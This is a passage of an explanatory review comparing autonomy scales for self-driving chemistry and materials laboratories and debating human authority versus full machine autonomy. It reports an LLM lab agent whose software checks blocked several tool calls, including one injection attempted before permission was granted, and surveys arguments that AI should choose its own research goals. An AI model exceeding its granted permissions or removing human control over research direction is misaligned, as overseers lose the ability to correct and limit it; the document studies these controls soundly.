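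By these criteria, it can be right to automate one function fully and another hardly at all. For example, a laboratory might let software calculate every yield, because mistakes are easy to find and correct, but leave the choice of a hazardous reagent to a chemist. On a single scale of autonomy, that design looks like an incomplete attempt to reach the next level.

### Military advice against levels

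Advisers to the US Department of Defense went further and recommended dropping levels as a design tool for drones and other unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". The task force thought levels drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought they wrongly implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a class of vehicles can run at one level for a whole mission. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* gives another reason for the rejection: the published levels rarely agree with one another.

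The task force wanted designers to state which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer, and to let that division change with the phase of the mission and the level of command. Laboratory campaigns also have phases. A chemist might choose the first 20 recipes to learn how the reaction behaves, let software choose the next 200, and then decide which experiments to repeat, so no single level would fit the whole campaign.

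The advice concerned the design of military vehicles, so it doesn't settle whether a university safety officer can use levels to decide who needs an inspection. It also counts against scales with two axes as well as those with one, because a two-axis scale still divides each axis into steps and gives a laboratory one position for the whole campaign.

### A matrix for laboratories

*Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science* (Tom, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known scale of this kind for SDLs. The scale scores hardware autonomy and software autonomy from 0 to 3 each and derives an overall level from the two scores.

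In Tobias and Wahab's summary, hardware scores 0 when people do the experiments by hand, 1 when machines do isolated tasks, and 2 when machines carry out several tasks in succession as a workflow. It scores 3 when people only restock, reset and maintain the equipment.

The software score depends on who sets the search space and who selects experiments within it. At 0, people do both. At 1, people set the space and a computer selects the experiments for a single cycle. At 2, the computer selects them over many cycles. At 3, labeled generative, the computer also sets the search space.

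For scores up to 2, the overall levels appear to run like this:

| | Hardware 0: by hand | Hardware 1: single tasks | Hardware 2: whole workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software 0: people select | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Software 1: computer selects, one cycle | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Software 2: computer selects, many cycles | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

In this part of the matrix, the overall level is the sum of the two scores:

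$$L = h + s \qquad (h, s \le 2)$$

Level 4 requires at least 2 on both axes, and Level 5 requires 3 on both.

Adding the scores lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on the other. Hung and colleagues' rule prevents this by taking the level of the least automated activity. The sum also hides the score on each axis. Three different cells give Level 2, including a laboratory where robots do all the physical work and people make all the decisions, and one where people do all the physical work and software makes all the decisions. Anyone who uses the matrix should therefore report both scores, with or without the overall level.

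Tobias and Wahab consider the overall levels comparable with those on the single scale, but this is hard to accept for some combinations of hardware and software ratings. A laboratory rated 1 for hardware and 2 for software is Level 3 overall, although people must do most of the physical steps in every cycle. On the single scale, a Level 3 laboratory needs people only when an anomaly occurs.

Tobias and Wahab list an SDL from 2022 that is close to this cell. It searched for better conditions for the Suzuki–Miyaura reaction, which joins two carbon-based fragments. The search covered 924 combinations of 11 pairs of starting materials, 7 catalysts, 3 solvents, 2 bases and 2 temperatures. Machines removed oxygen from the vials, heated them and stirred them. People dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials and analysed the products. A machine-learning model of the yield guided the search, which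 found substantially better conditions than those chemists had widely used.

### Who sets the search space

The step from software 2 to software 3 is the most important on either axis. In the Suzuki–Miyaura search, people had chosen the seven catalysts. An algorithm that only selects experiments could find the best of the 924 combinations, but trying an eighth catalyst would require an algorithm that sets the search space.

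This changes what a person can check in advance. At one minute per recipe, a chemist could read all 924 in about 15 hours. Many search spaces are far too large for that, though a chemist can still inspect the list of ingredients and the limits on each setting. When software sets the space, there may be no list to inspect before the campaign starts. The chemist then has to write general rules, such as a ban on certain classes of compound, and a person or a program has to check each new proposal against them.

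The oxidant agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* is on the cautious side of this line because it cannot change the limits a researcher approved for its campaign. King describes a similar restriction in SAMPLE, which designs, makes and tests proteins in a closed loop, but only in search spaces that people defined beforehand.

Tobias and Wahab give IBM's RoboRXN a software score of 3. Its models proposed candidate photoacid generators, compounds that release acid when exposed to light. The system then worked out how to make them and synthesised the final choice. But IBM's researchers had decided to look for photoacid generators. A computer can set the search space by inventing molecules, while people still limit it by choosing the kind of molecule and the properties that count as success. The software score alone doesn't show which of those choices the machine made.

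### Who carries the results back

*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) grades autonomy by the points where a person has to interact with the system.

In a piecewise system, a person takes the measurements to the algorithm and takes its next recipe to the equipment. In a semi-closed loop, the algorithm and the equipment communicate directly, but a person still has to do a step in each round, such as taking a measurement on a separate instrument or resetting the reactor. In a closed loop, the system runs the experiments, analyzes the results, resets itself and selects the next experiment without human help. A self-motivated system would also define and pursue its own scientific objectives. Volk and Abolhasani wrote that no platform had reached this level.

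Volk and Abolhasani use "closed loop" more strictly than the matrix does. On the matrix, software level 2 means that a laboratory runs many "closed-loop" cycles, even if people do every experiment by hand. Volk and Abolhasani would call such a manual laboratory "piecewise", because a person carries each result back to the algorithm.

A piecewise design is the easiest to build, since it needs no robot interfaces and no automatic data analysis. It can also be the better choice when experiments are costly, because a person sees every recipe before it runs and can throw out the erroneous ones. The check pays for itself when

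$$p \times C > r$$

where *p* is the chance that it prevents a wasted experiment, *C* is the cost of that experiment and *r* is the cost of the check. If each run consumes £2,000 of a rare material and a chemist's 15-minute review costs £15, the review pays as long as it stops more than one wasted run in 133. If a run costs £2, the review costs more than it could ever save, unless the mistake would also damage something or hurt someone. A chemist who rejects good recipes along with bad ones makes the check less worthwhile, and the formula leaves that out.

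A piecewise design is slow, and Volk and Abolhasani consider it impractical for studies that need dense data, such as Bayesian optimisation over many variables. Reviewing 2,000 recipes at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours. They recommend the semi-closed loop for batch work and for detailed measurements that are hard to build into the equipment.

Moving from piecewise to closed loop isn't always an improvement. A materials laboratory that runs five expensive experiments a week may have good reason to stay piecewise, even if it could afford to connect the algorithm to its furnaces.

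### Two laboratories at Level 2

Two hypothetical laboratories that study the same reaction illustrate the difference between the scales. In the robot-run laboratory, a chemist writes a list of 96 recipes. Robots weigh, mix and heat the ingredients, and instruments measure the products and calculate the yields. The chemist studies the results and writes the next list.

In the hand-run laboratory, a chemist sets the search space at the start. Each morning the software picks eight recipes, and a technician mixes, heats and measures them and types in the yields. The software uses those yields to pick eight more.

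| Scale | Robot-run laboratory | Hand-run laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues: gathering information | Automatic | Manual |
| Analysing it | Partly automatic | Automatic |
| Deciding | Manual | Automatic |
| Acting | Automatic | Manual |
| Tom and colleagues: hardware and software | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Tom and colleagues: overall | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Volk and Abolhasani | No category, as no algorithm selects experiments | Piecewise |

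The two laboratories are opposites in almost every row and identical in overall level, and they need different oversight.

In the robot-run laboratory, a chemist has thought about every recipe, so the greater danger is in carrying them out. A misplaced decimal point or a swapped bottle can affect all 96 vials before anyone looks. A second person should check the list and the loaded bottles before the run, and the equipment needs sensors that can shut off a heater or stop an arm. But nobody has to stand next to the vials while they heat.

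In the hand-run laboratory, no chemist has thought about today's eight recipes. The technician may be excellent at handling liquids but have no reason to know that two of the ingredients should never be mixed. A technician who only follows instructions isn't reviewing the recipes, so having one present at every step is not a safeguard. The technician is also the person closest to the flask. This laboratory needs a chemist to review the recipes each morning, clear hazard information for the technician, and an understanding that the technician may refuse to run a recipe.

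Bad data also affect the two laboratories differently. If the technician types 83 instead of 38, the software uses the wrong number to make its next choices without a person checking it first. Because of this risk, *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* calls for traceable records of measurements, calibration, sample histories and failures. A false reading in the robot-run laboratory can mislead the chemist too, but the chemist has a chance to catch it before it influences another experiment.

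If the two groups merged, using the robots of one and the planning software of the other, the combined laboratory would score 2 on both axes, making it Level 4. It would need both the checks on the equipment and the checks on the recipes. But no one would see the recipes before they were mixed, as the chemist who chose them did in one laboratory and the technician who mixed them did in the other. Separate scores help find this gap only if readers consider the combination as well as each score.

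### Reporting autonomy apart from everything else

King separates autonomy from other qualities of a system instead of dividing autonomy itself. In his 2026 survey, he wants researchers to report it separately from six other things:

- capability, or how well the system performs
- generality, or the range of domains in which it works
- scale, meaning the number of hypotheses, experiments, agents and laboratories it coordinates
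- reliability, or how often it makes errors and how serious they are
- scientific significance, or the importance of what it discovers
- risk, meaning what could follow from failure or misuse

He points out that a level of autonomy does not by itself measure intelligence or scientific merit. A Level 3 system can produce important discoveries, while a Level 5 system can produce trivial or wrong results. A very capable system may also run under close supervision because the law or safety requires it, in which case its low level of autonomy is not evidence of low ability.

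King wants one six-level framework for autonomy itself and objects to several overlapping ones. His levels depend on how much people intervene in the scientific process. The robot-run laboratory would be at Level 0, however good its robots are, because people formulate the hypotheses and experiments and draw the conclusions. The hand-run laboratory would probably be at Level 2, where a system may propose experiments but people transfer information or approve the next step. The search space also matters in King's framework. At Level 3, the machine works within a predefined question and experimental space, and at Level 4 it formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people define.

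King names the six other qualities but gives no units for them. Volk and Abolhasani offer measures for some. For example, they define precision, one part of reliability, as the spread of results across repeats of the same experiment. They recommend alternating the test recipe with random ones, since repeating it back to back can bias the result. A laboratory could report its precision in its first paper, but probably not its significance, which is much harder to measure and which researchers may disagree about for years.

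### Whether rules and funders can use a profile

Supporters of a single ladder object on practical grounds that a funder with 200 applications needs to compare them and a regulator needs a threshold. A single number lets them rank laboratories, which a profile often doesn't, since a score of 2 and 0 is neither higher nor lower than 0 and 2. Ginkgo Bioworks also uses its ladder as a roadmap, and a company can explain "the next level" to investors and customers far more easily than a move across a matrix.

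The objection is strongest where robots and software advance together. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* describes each higher level as an increase in both software intelligence and hardware control. A single number would lose very little information if that held everywhere, but *AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes algorithms, hardware and infrastructure as partly independent routes to autonomy, and some real systems score much higher on one axis of the matrix than the other. King's survey includes Co-Scientist and Robin, which use language models to generate biomedical hypotheses but lack a fully automated way to test them physically. The matrix also has no axis for the infrastructure that connects instruments, data and people, although communication between the steps was what held back the battery project that Hung and colleagues rated.

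Rating a lab with a single number also produces less agreement than supporters of the approach promise. Tobias and Wahab put the mobile robotic chemist at Level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts it at the fourth of five levels. Tobias and Wahab put A-Lab, a system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders, at Level 4, but Le Houx cites it as a demonstration of Level 5, in which the system comes up with the hypothesis itself. In Tobias and Wahab's account, A-Lab receives its target compounds and then proposes up to five ways to make each one. Whether that counts as Level 5 depends on whether the search space is the set of targets or the set of recipes, and anyone rating A-Lab on the software axis would have to say which they meant. A single agreed scale would remove some of these disagreements,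 but only if its definitions also specified the search space.

A rule can also use one score instead of a whole profile. Wherever the software score is 1 or more, a university could require someone to approve the search space and to check each recipe the software picks before it runs. Wherever the hardware score is 2 or more, it could require automatic shut-offs. These rules are no harder to apply than rules based on levels. They would require recipe checks in the hand-run laboratory and shut-offs in the robot-run one, whereas a rule for Level 2 would treat the two alike. Car regulators already have to deal with two facts about a driving feature, its level and its operational design domain. But King's full list of seven ratings, some of them matters of opinion, would suit a research paper better than a regulation.

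Funding is harder because a funder does have to rank applications. But a single scale doesn't avoid the problem of weighing robots against software. It only fixes the weights in advance. A more general version of the sum is

$$L_w = h + w\,s$$

where *w* is the weight given to software. With *w* = 1, the robot-run and hand-run laboratories tie at 2. With *w* = 2, the hand-run laboratory scores 4 and the robot-run one still scores 2. A funder who wants new hypotheses and one who wants reliable production of samples should not use the same weight.

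### Whether software matters more

Tobias and Wahab call software autonomy "preeminent" for the advancement of science. They argue that laboratory robots may be faster and more consistent than people but almost never do anything a person couldn't, while progress depends most on the intellectual content of experiments. If they are right, it is wrong to weight hardware and software equally in the matrix's overall level, at least as a measure of scientific value.

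Some evidence favours separate scales. The Suzuki–Miyaura search succeeded even though people dispensed the liquids and analysed the products. Adam's questionable conclusion about the yeast gene BCY1 came from a missing idea, which better robots could not have supplied.

Volk and Abolhasani provide evidence on the other side. They simulated an optimisation over six variables and added random noise to the results, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. As the noise increased, the same algorithm found worse solutions and its model became less certain. They add that a high rate of experiments often can't compensate for imprecise ones. Part of the reason is simple statistics. The random error in an average of *n* repeats is

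$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so reducing the noise from 0.2 to 0.1 takes four runs of every recipe. Repeats don't remove a constant error, such as a balance that always reads 5 per cent high.

This result comes from a simulation on a mathematical surface, and precision isn't the same as autonomy, since a careful technician can be more precise than a badly calibrated robot. The result is a good argument against buying a sophisticated algorithm for an imprecise laboratory, but only a partial answer to Tobias and Wahab.

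Hardware determines which algorithms a laboratory can use, because some methods need so much data that only a closed loop can supply it. Volk and Abolhasani describe a droplet reactor of their own that took about 100 measurements an hour during a study with long reaction times, and could take more than 1,200 at full speed. A technician could probably make any one of those measurements by hand but not all of them, and without them the software would have too little data to learn from.

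For a search with a fixed goal, the total time is roughly the number of experiments multiplied by the time each one takes:

$$T = N \times t$$

Better selection reduces the number of recipes, *N*, and better robots reduce the time per recipe, *t*. A campaign of 400 recipes at two hours each takes 800 hours. It takes 200 hours if the software cuts the number of recipes to 100 or the robots cut the time per recipe to 30 minutes, and 50 hours with both improvements. Neither kind of autonomy matters more than the other when time is the only concern.

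Choosing experiments well matters more when materials are expensive. If every recipe uses £50 of catalyst, the original campaign uses £20,000 worth. Better selection cuts that to £5,000, while faster robots don't reduce it at all. Tobias and Wahab's claim is therefore most convincing for costly experiments, where a piecewise laboratory with a good algorithm can do well without robots, and for questions where the difficult part is thinking of the right experiment. It is weakest for the large optimisation campaigns that make up much of today's SDL work.

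## The case for keeping people in authority

A machine may be able to make decisions that nobody has authorised it to make. For example, software searching for a better reaction yield might be able to propose an eighth catalyst when the chemist lets it use only seven. Most scales of laboratory autonomy grade what the machine does, but some researchers think what people permit it to do matters more. They also think a laboratory should stop short of full autonomy, however capable its machines become.

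*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* separates capability from permission. A language model may propose an action, but it should not have unrestricted authority to turn its text into physical work. The review's five levels follow from this separation. At L1 the system only advises. At L2 it can also run software and search databases. At L3 its procedures control equipment, but a person authorises the key steps or deals with exceptions. At L4 it selects and runs experiments by itself within a predefined safe domain. At L5 it can rewrite its plans, recover from failures and pursue a long project with little help, but still under explicit controls on safety, resources and access.

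An L5 system on this scale might redesign a whole synthesis overnight and still have no access to a regulated reagent, because the definition of L5 includes such restrictions. Beal and Rogers define their top level by how little is left for people to do, so a locked reagent store would look like a shortcoming on their scale.

### The BASE scale for shared facilities

Le Houx calls his scale Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments (BASE). He wrote it for X-ray and neutron facilities, and his main example is a high-nickel battery cathode, whose particles fail at rare notches in their surface. The stress at a notch reaches about 85 megapascals, more than twice the 39 at which the material yields, while the rest of the particle only flexes. A team that wants to see how such particles fail could work at any of six levels:

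- Level 0, manual: people align the sample, take the measurements and decide what to do next. On a long shift they tire and miss brief events.
- Level 1, scripted: the equipment scans the whole particle on a fixed grid. Le Houx estimates that more than 90 per cent of the beam time goes on material that is nowhere near failing.
- Level 2, reflexive: the system uses simple signals to keep the particle centred and in focus, but has no model of what it is measuring.
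- Level 3, heuristic: the team defines the features that matter, and the system finds the notches and concentrates its measurements there.
- Level 4, supervisory: an agent plans the work across many samples, and a person can veto its larger changes of plan.
- Level 5, autonomous: the system forms its own hypothesis about why particles fail, tests it and revises its physical model, with no person involved.

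The hardest technical step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Unlike a car's camera, which records a recognisable stop sign, an X-ray detector often records projections that can't be interpreted until software reconstructs the object. A Level 3 system then compares the measurements with a digital twin, a physics-based simulation of how the sample normally behaves, and flags any mismatch as a possible discovery. For the cathode, it would first measure ordinary particles, then look for any whose diffraction peak has an unusual shape, meaning that a measure of the shape is more than three standard deviations above the average.

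People keep a good deal of authority at Level 3. They choose the feature to look for and set the sample types, beam energies and range of movement within which the agent may work.

### Experiments too fast for approval

People can't exercise that authority one measurement at a time, because the system has to keep up with the sample. Le Houx's timing condition gives the loop a tenth of the time in which the sample changes noticeably. For the crack that grows at 1 micrometre per second, seen at a resolution of 100 nanometres, that is 10 milliseconds. Five delays have to fit within it: the times needed to read the detector, send the data, reconstruct the object, decide what to do and move the equipment. But one detector frame of 100 megabytes is 800 megabits, and a 10-gigabit link needs

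$$\frac{800\ \text{Mbit}}{10{,}000\ \text{Mbit/s}} = 80\ \text{ms}$$

to move it. Sending the data takes eight times the entire budget before any computer has started work on it. The result doesn't depend on a strict safety factor either. A factor of two instead of ten would allow 50 milliseconds, which is still too little.

The team could study a crack that grows at an eighth of the speed, or accept a resolution of 800 nanometres, but even then the transfer would take all the available time. A link ten times faster would cut the transfer to 8 milliseconds and leave 2 milliseconds for everything else. Le Houx suggests faster computing close to the detector, and replacing the full three-dimensional reconstruction with something smaller, such as a few flat projections.

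If none of this works, the system falls back to passive recording, as at Level 1. A person couldn't take over the steering, because people need roughly 200 milliseconds just to react to something they see. In that time the crack grows by 200 nanometres, twice the distance the team wanted to resolve. A person can only stop the run or study the recording afterwards.

Requiring a person to approve every measurement would therefore rule out active control of such an experiment. People who want authority over the experiment have to set limits before it starts or make the slower decisions, such as which sample to study next.

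### The threshold before Level 4

Le Houx places what he calls a liability threshold between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 1 script does the same thing every time, so a scientist can read it and know where the motors will go. A Level 4 agent acts on probabilities, so nobody can predict its every move from its code. If the agent drives a motor too far or damages a unique piece of equipment, he argues, liability extends beyond the operator to the process that certified the agent.

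He would therefore keep Level 4 agents off valuable equipment until they have a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He would also require an agent to pass a test on a simulated beamline before it could control the real one.

Once it is running, a Level 4 agent proposes changes of strategy, and the operator can veto any significant departure from the plan. The veto is practical because these decisions arise from sample to sample rather than with every detector frame. But it depends on a good definition of "significant". If the agent's rules treat a change of sample as routine, an operator who would have objected may never be told about it.

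Le Houx would also restrict Level 4 at first to predictable work, such as mapping how a material responds across a range of settings. Experiments that probe unknown kinds of failure would stay at Level 3, where a person checks the findings, because an agent built to seek surprising data may pursue a detector glitch as readily as a new phenomenon. He wants the agent to run a calibration check whenever it meets an anomaly, but he doesn't yet trust it to tell the two apart alone. Enthusiasts for machine discovery hope for roughly the opposite of this arrangement, which gives the most exploratory research the least autonomy.

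He objects to Level 5 at shared facilities because of the consequences of failure and the variety of the experiments. An agent with no fixed plan could drive equipment into a detector. It could also cause a beam loss, and the sudden heat could damage the magnet arrays that produce the X-rays. Many experiments at a synchrotron use the same beam, so one visitor's agent could interrupt everyone else's work. And because each team brings different samples and equipment, an agent's success in last week's experiment is weak evidence that it will run this week's safely.

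These reasons are good at a synchrotron but much weaker in a laboratory where the worst likely outcome is a tray of spoiled vials. The BASE scale is also still a proposal. Le Houx argues for it from engineering constraints and estimates of efficiency, and has not compared accident rates at different levels of autonomy.

### An agent inside an approved campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* demonstrates limited authority on a real instrument. The task was to find which oxidant, and how much of it, best turns p-toluidine, a simple compound, into an organic dye.

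A researcher tells the agent what the campaign requires. The agent drafts the limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the wells it may sample and the maximum number of injections. Each injection is one measurement of one sample. The researcher approves or rejects the draft, and separately gives the agent permission to act. The agent then needs no further approval while it stays within the limits, and the researcher can withdraw permission at any time.

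| The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|
| Choose which approved well to measure next | Measure an unregistered sample or a well outside the approved set |
| Repeat a failed measurement | Exceed the number of injections or use another method |
| Interpret the data and record the results | Delete records or alter the log of its own actions |
| End the campaign when it has an answer | Approve a campaign or command the instrument directly |

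Software outside the language model enforces these limits. During the campaign the agent made 465 calls to its tools, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. In one case, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled its permission to do so. The software blocked the request, and the agent posted a note asking the researcher to enable the permission. Two refusals stopped the agent from starting a campaign that already existed. The other nine involved duplicate requests, a full queue or an instrument already in use, which are closer to scheduling problems than questions of authority. The checks worked, but only one or perhaps three of these cases tested the limits on the agent's authority, and there was no deliberate attempt to get round the checks.

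People prepared the samples by hand in 28 wells. Of these, 24 held six oxidant systems at four strengths each, and four held controls. The agent then ordered the measurements by liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry (LC–MS). Its longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted nearly eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

Potassium permanganate gave by far the most product signal. The next three oxidant systems gave at most about 8 per cent as much and were too close together to rank. Some wells used up nearly all the starting material but made very little dye, so a simple program that ranked them by consumption would have chosen badly. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a reference sample confirmed it. However, each condition was tested in only one well, and even the best gave only about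 30 per cent of the theoretical yield.

The researcher had told the agent to measure every well, so the screen couldn't show whether it would choose the right wells if it could measure fewer. The team tested this in 23 replays, in which a simulated instrument returned the stored result for any well the agent picked. The agent never found the best condition with one or two injections, but it did in two of three replays with four injections and in all 14 with eight or more. A random choice of eight wells would include the best one only 29 per cent of the time.

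The limit also seems to have changed how the agent searched. Under tight limits, it typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection. When it had enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st. That was a single run, but it suggests that whoever approves the limit may also be determining how the agent searches.

The agent only measured finished samples, so a bad choice would mostly have wasted instrument time. The checks would block an injection over the limit but would not detect a dangerous mixture. The team also did not test the emergency stop during the campaign.

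### Safeguards before autonomy

Much more can go wrong when an agent can mix chemicals or handle microbes. Tang, Jin and colleagues argued in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024) for putting safeguards ahead of autonomy in scientific agents built on language models. They expanded the argument in *Risks of AI scientists* (2025).

An agent can follow every step of a synthesis correctly and still produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have expected. Actions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in sequence, so a filter that checks each output separately may miss the danger. Agents often lack specialist knowledge of hazards and plan poorly for long-term consequences. Existing safety tests for scientific agents mostly measure whether the agents refuse malicious requests, which does little to prevent accidents during legitimate work. Tang and colleagues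 conclude that developers must put risk control ahead of further autonomy.

In practice, they would give an agent a fixed list of possible actions, much as a coding agent might be able to read files but not write them. The agent would start with well-understood, low-risk tasks and gain more permissions as it met safety targets. They suggest that a committee of experts might have to approve each request to use tools that could cause serious harm.

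The group reasoned about the risks but did not measure them or test attacks on existing systems. Granting permission gradually also depends on how well an agent's safety record predicts its behaviour on the next task. After 1,000 runs without an accident, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the accident rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and only for similar work. A year of handling water-based solutions safely is little evidence that an agent will handle flammable solvents safely.

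Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, give a reason for human authority that would apply even if a machine never had an accident. People choose research questions for personal, social, political and economic reasons, and nobody can yet be sure that questions chosen by a machine would serve human values. Even a harmless question can waste money and materials. They want people to control the direction of research, with very few exceptions, and to stay in the loop so that somebody is accountable for the work. This argument supports human authority over a laboratory's goals much more than over decisions such as which well to measure next.

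### Approval by step or by campaign

The strongest objection is that human approval slows the work and may become a formality. Supporters of limits largely concede the delay. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough checks take more time, and *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (2026) predicts resistance to any rule that reserves some research tasks for people. It compares such rules to teaching children to write by hand, which teachers still do for its other benefits, although typing is faster.

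The delay can be considerable. Suppose a campaign has *N* experiments, each takes a time *t*, and a request waits a time *w* for a person to approve it. Approval by step and approval by campaign then take

$$T_{\text{step}} = N(t + w), \qquad T_{\text{campaign}} = Nt + w$$

If a campaign has 20 injections of 15 minutes each and the average wait for a reviewer is 30 minutes, it takes 15 hours when each injection is reviewed separately and five and a half when the whole campaign is reviewed once. Even if that single review took two hours, the campaign would finish in seven.

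A person who approves hundreds of sensible requests may also stop reading them. Resnik and colleagues warn that as AI systems improve, scientists may pay less attention and neglect their duty to oversee them. They cite accidents with autonomous cars as examples of such complacency. They say people must remain vigilant, but that is hard to turn into a procedure. Experiments on supervision could measure how well people manage it in practice.

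*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* proposes that the researcher approve the campaign once instead of approving each step. Software then checks every request against the approved limits, and people handle only the exceptions. This answers most of the complaint that human approval is slow, and it lets the researcher focus on one substantial decision rather than many trivial ones.

Campaign approval does less to address the worry about formality. The agent drafts the limits, so the researcher may approve plausible text without having worked out what it should contain. About 20 minutes after approving the oxidant campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the new figure went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval process. This change was harmless, but in a campaign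 that mixed chemicals, the same shortcut could raise a temperature limit without review. A laboratory that relies on campaign approval therefore also needs a formal way to change the limits.

A laboratory can also combine the two kinds of approval by sending only critical requests to the committee that Tang and colleagues suggest. A chemist might approve a campaign of 400 recipes in advance but require a person to approve any recipe that runs above 90 °C for more than two hours. If 5 per cent of the recipes exceed that limit, the chemist reads 20 requests instead of 400 and has a specific reason to look closely at each one.

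## The case for full autonomy

Supporters of human authority look for faster forms of approval, but other researchers would rather remove the wait altogether because they see people as the slowest and least repeatable part of research. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that human limits in "expertise, physical capability, and sleep cycles" have long held back discovery.

Someone who works 40 hours a week is away from the laboratory for the other 128. Even a person who never slept would limit the pace. Suppose each cycle takes ten hours, nine for the machines and one for a person who reloads the equipment and chooses the next experiment. Machines ten times faster would cut the cycle to 1.9 hours, and machines a hundred times faster would cut it to about 1.1. No machine could make it more than ten times as fast, because

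$$\text{greatest speed-up} = \frac{t_{\text{machines}} + t_{\text{person}}}{t_{\text{person}}} = \frac{9 + 1}{1} = 10$$

To go any faster, the laboratory has to shorten the person's hour or do without it.

The other complaint about human experimenters is poor repeatability. JST's *Progress Report* on a Japanese project to build AI-robot scientists says that even skilled life scientists often fail at delicate work under a microscope because of their physical limits. It also acknowledges that existing robots are good at routine handling of rigid objects but struggle with less routine tasks, so replacing the person doesn't yet solve the problem. *About the Project*, on the project's AI Robot Scientists website, gives another reason for autonomy. Robots could do science in places people can't enter, such as outer space and the deep sea, where a laboratory couldn't call a technician.

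### The Nobel Turing Challenge

*Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) sets the most ambitious target, which is for AI systems to do research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. The prize is only a symbol of the standard Kitano has in mind, and he wants a steady flow of discoveries rather than a single one. The challenge's first goal is a machine that does research highly autonomously and on a large scale. The second is a machine that also chooses its own topics strategically and can explain why its discoveries matter.

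Kitano argues for full autonomy partly because of its speed. He also thinks that scientists, by choosing projects they expect to be important, miss discoveries whose value shows only later. For example, finding B, which leads to a new treatment, might depend on finding A, which looks almost worthless. If finding C looks moderately interesting but leads nowhere, a researcher who ranks projects by expected importance will still choose C over A. Kitano would have the machine generate and test as many hypotheses as it can without ranking them by importance first. He cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 as a discovery that combined basic research from seemingly distant areas.

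Kitano also cites an accident in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory, where an intern used far too high a concentration of chemicals and a thin film formed. Shirakawa noticed the film, worked out how to make it reliably, and went on to develop conductive polymers with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger. Kitano interprets the intern's mistake as a random step outside the normal search space. A machine could take such steps on purpose, for example by trying concentrations a thousand times higher or lower than usual.

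Kitano expects critics to call this brute force, and he answers with the history of board games. AI researchers once widely believed that brute force could not master chess. The Go program AlphaGo learned from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves, played only against itself and became the stronger player. Kitano admits that science differs from Go because the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite, published knowledge is imprecise and often wrong, and each test may take time and use up materials.

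Kitano would make the problem manageable by starting with one form of hypothesis, about molecular mechanisms in biology. Even this space is very large. Yeast has roughly 6,000 genes, which makes about 18 million pairs. At Adam's top rate of 1,000 experiments a day, testing each pair once would take 49 years, and testing each group of three genes once would take nearly 100,000. Much faster equipment could test all the pairs but could hardly test all the groups of three. Kitano accepts that resources are limited and that the machine will have to sample the space. But it will need a rule for choosing what to sample, and that rule is likely to bring back some judgement about what is promising.

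### Three meanings of full autonomy

People use "full autonomy" to mean that nobody does physical work in the laboratory, that nobody chooses the experiments, or that nobody chooses the goal. A laboratory can have one of these without the others. A cloud laboratory, for example, might one day run without staff while its customers choose every experiment.

Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation*, want a laboratory that needs no manual work from people. Scientists would still think of the experiments, but nobody would have to set them up, restock the shelves or clean up afterwards. In a University of Tsukuba (2025) press release, Tahara-Arai says the aim is to eliminate people's work in the laboratory rather than reduce it. Ochiai mentions science-fiction facilities that keep running after humanity has gone, and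 hopes to make such a system as likely as he can in his lifetime.

Kitano's plan includes an intermediate stage, which he calls semi-autonomous, where people still set the goal but no longer choose the experiments. A researcher might ask for a way to turn one type of cell into another, and the machine would work out which interventions to test and in what order. He thinks "cure cancer" would be too abstract a request, at least at first.

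Kitano means autonomy in the last sense, with no human choosing the goal, when he describes the AI scientist as an explorer. Zhang and colleagues share this long-term aim. The top level of their four-level scale is a self-improving discovery loop that surpasses human experts in specific domains, although they acknowledge that current systems are far from fully autonomous. *"The AI Scientist" and some metascientific considerations* draws the same line between AI as a tool, where people decide what to solve, and AI as a scientist that thinks for itself.

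Takahashi's *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* (2024) proposes seven levels of autonomy for scientific AI, numbered 0 to 6 and inspired by the SAE levels. He argues that the usefulness of any automation is proportional to how far it reduces or simplifies human operation and instruction. Operation is the manual work, and instruction is the choice of experiments and goals. By this argument, a higher level would usually be better, although SAE International insists that a higher level isn't a better one. Takahashi's measure leaves out the quality of the results, so a laboratory that needed no instructions would count as very useful even if it discovered nothing of interest.

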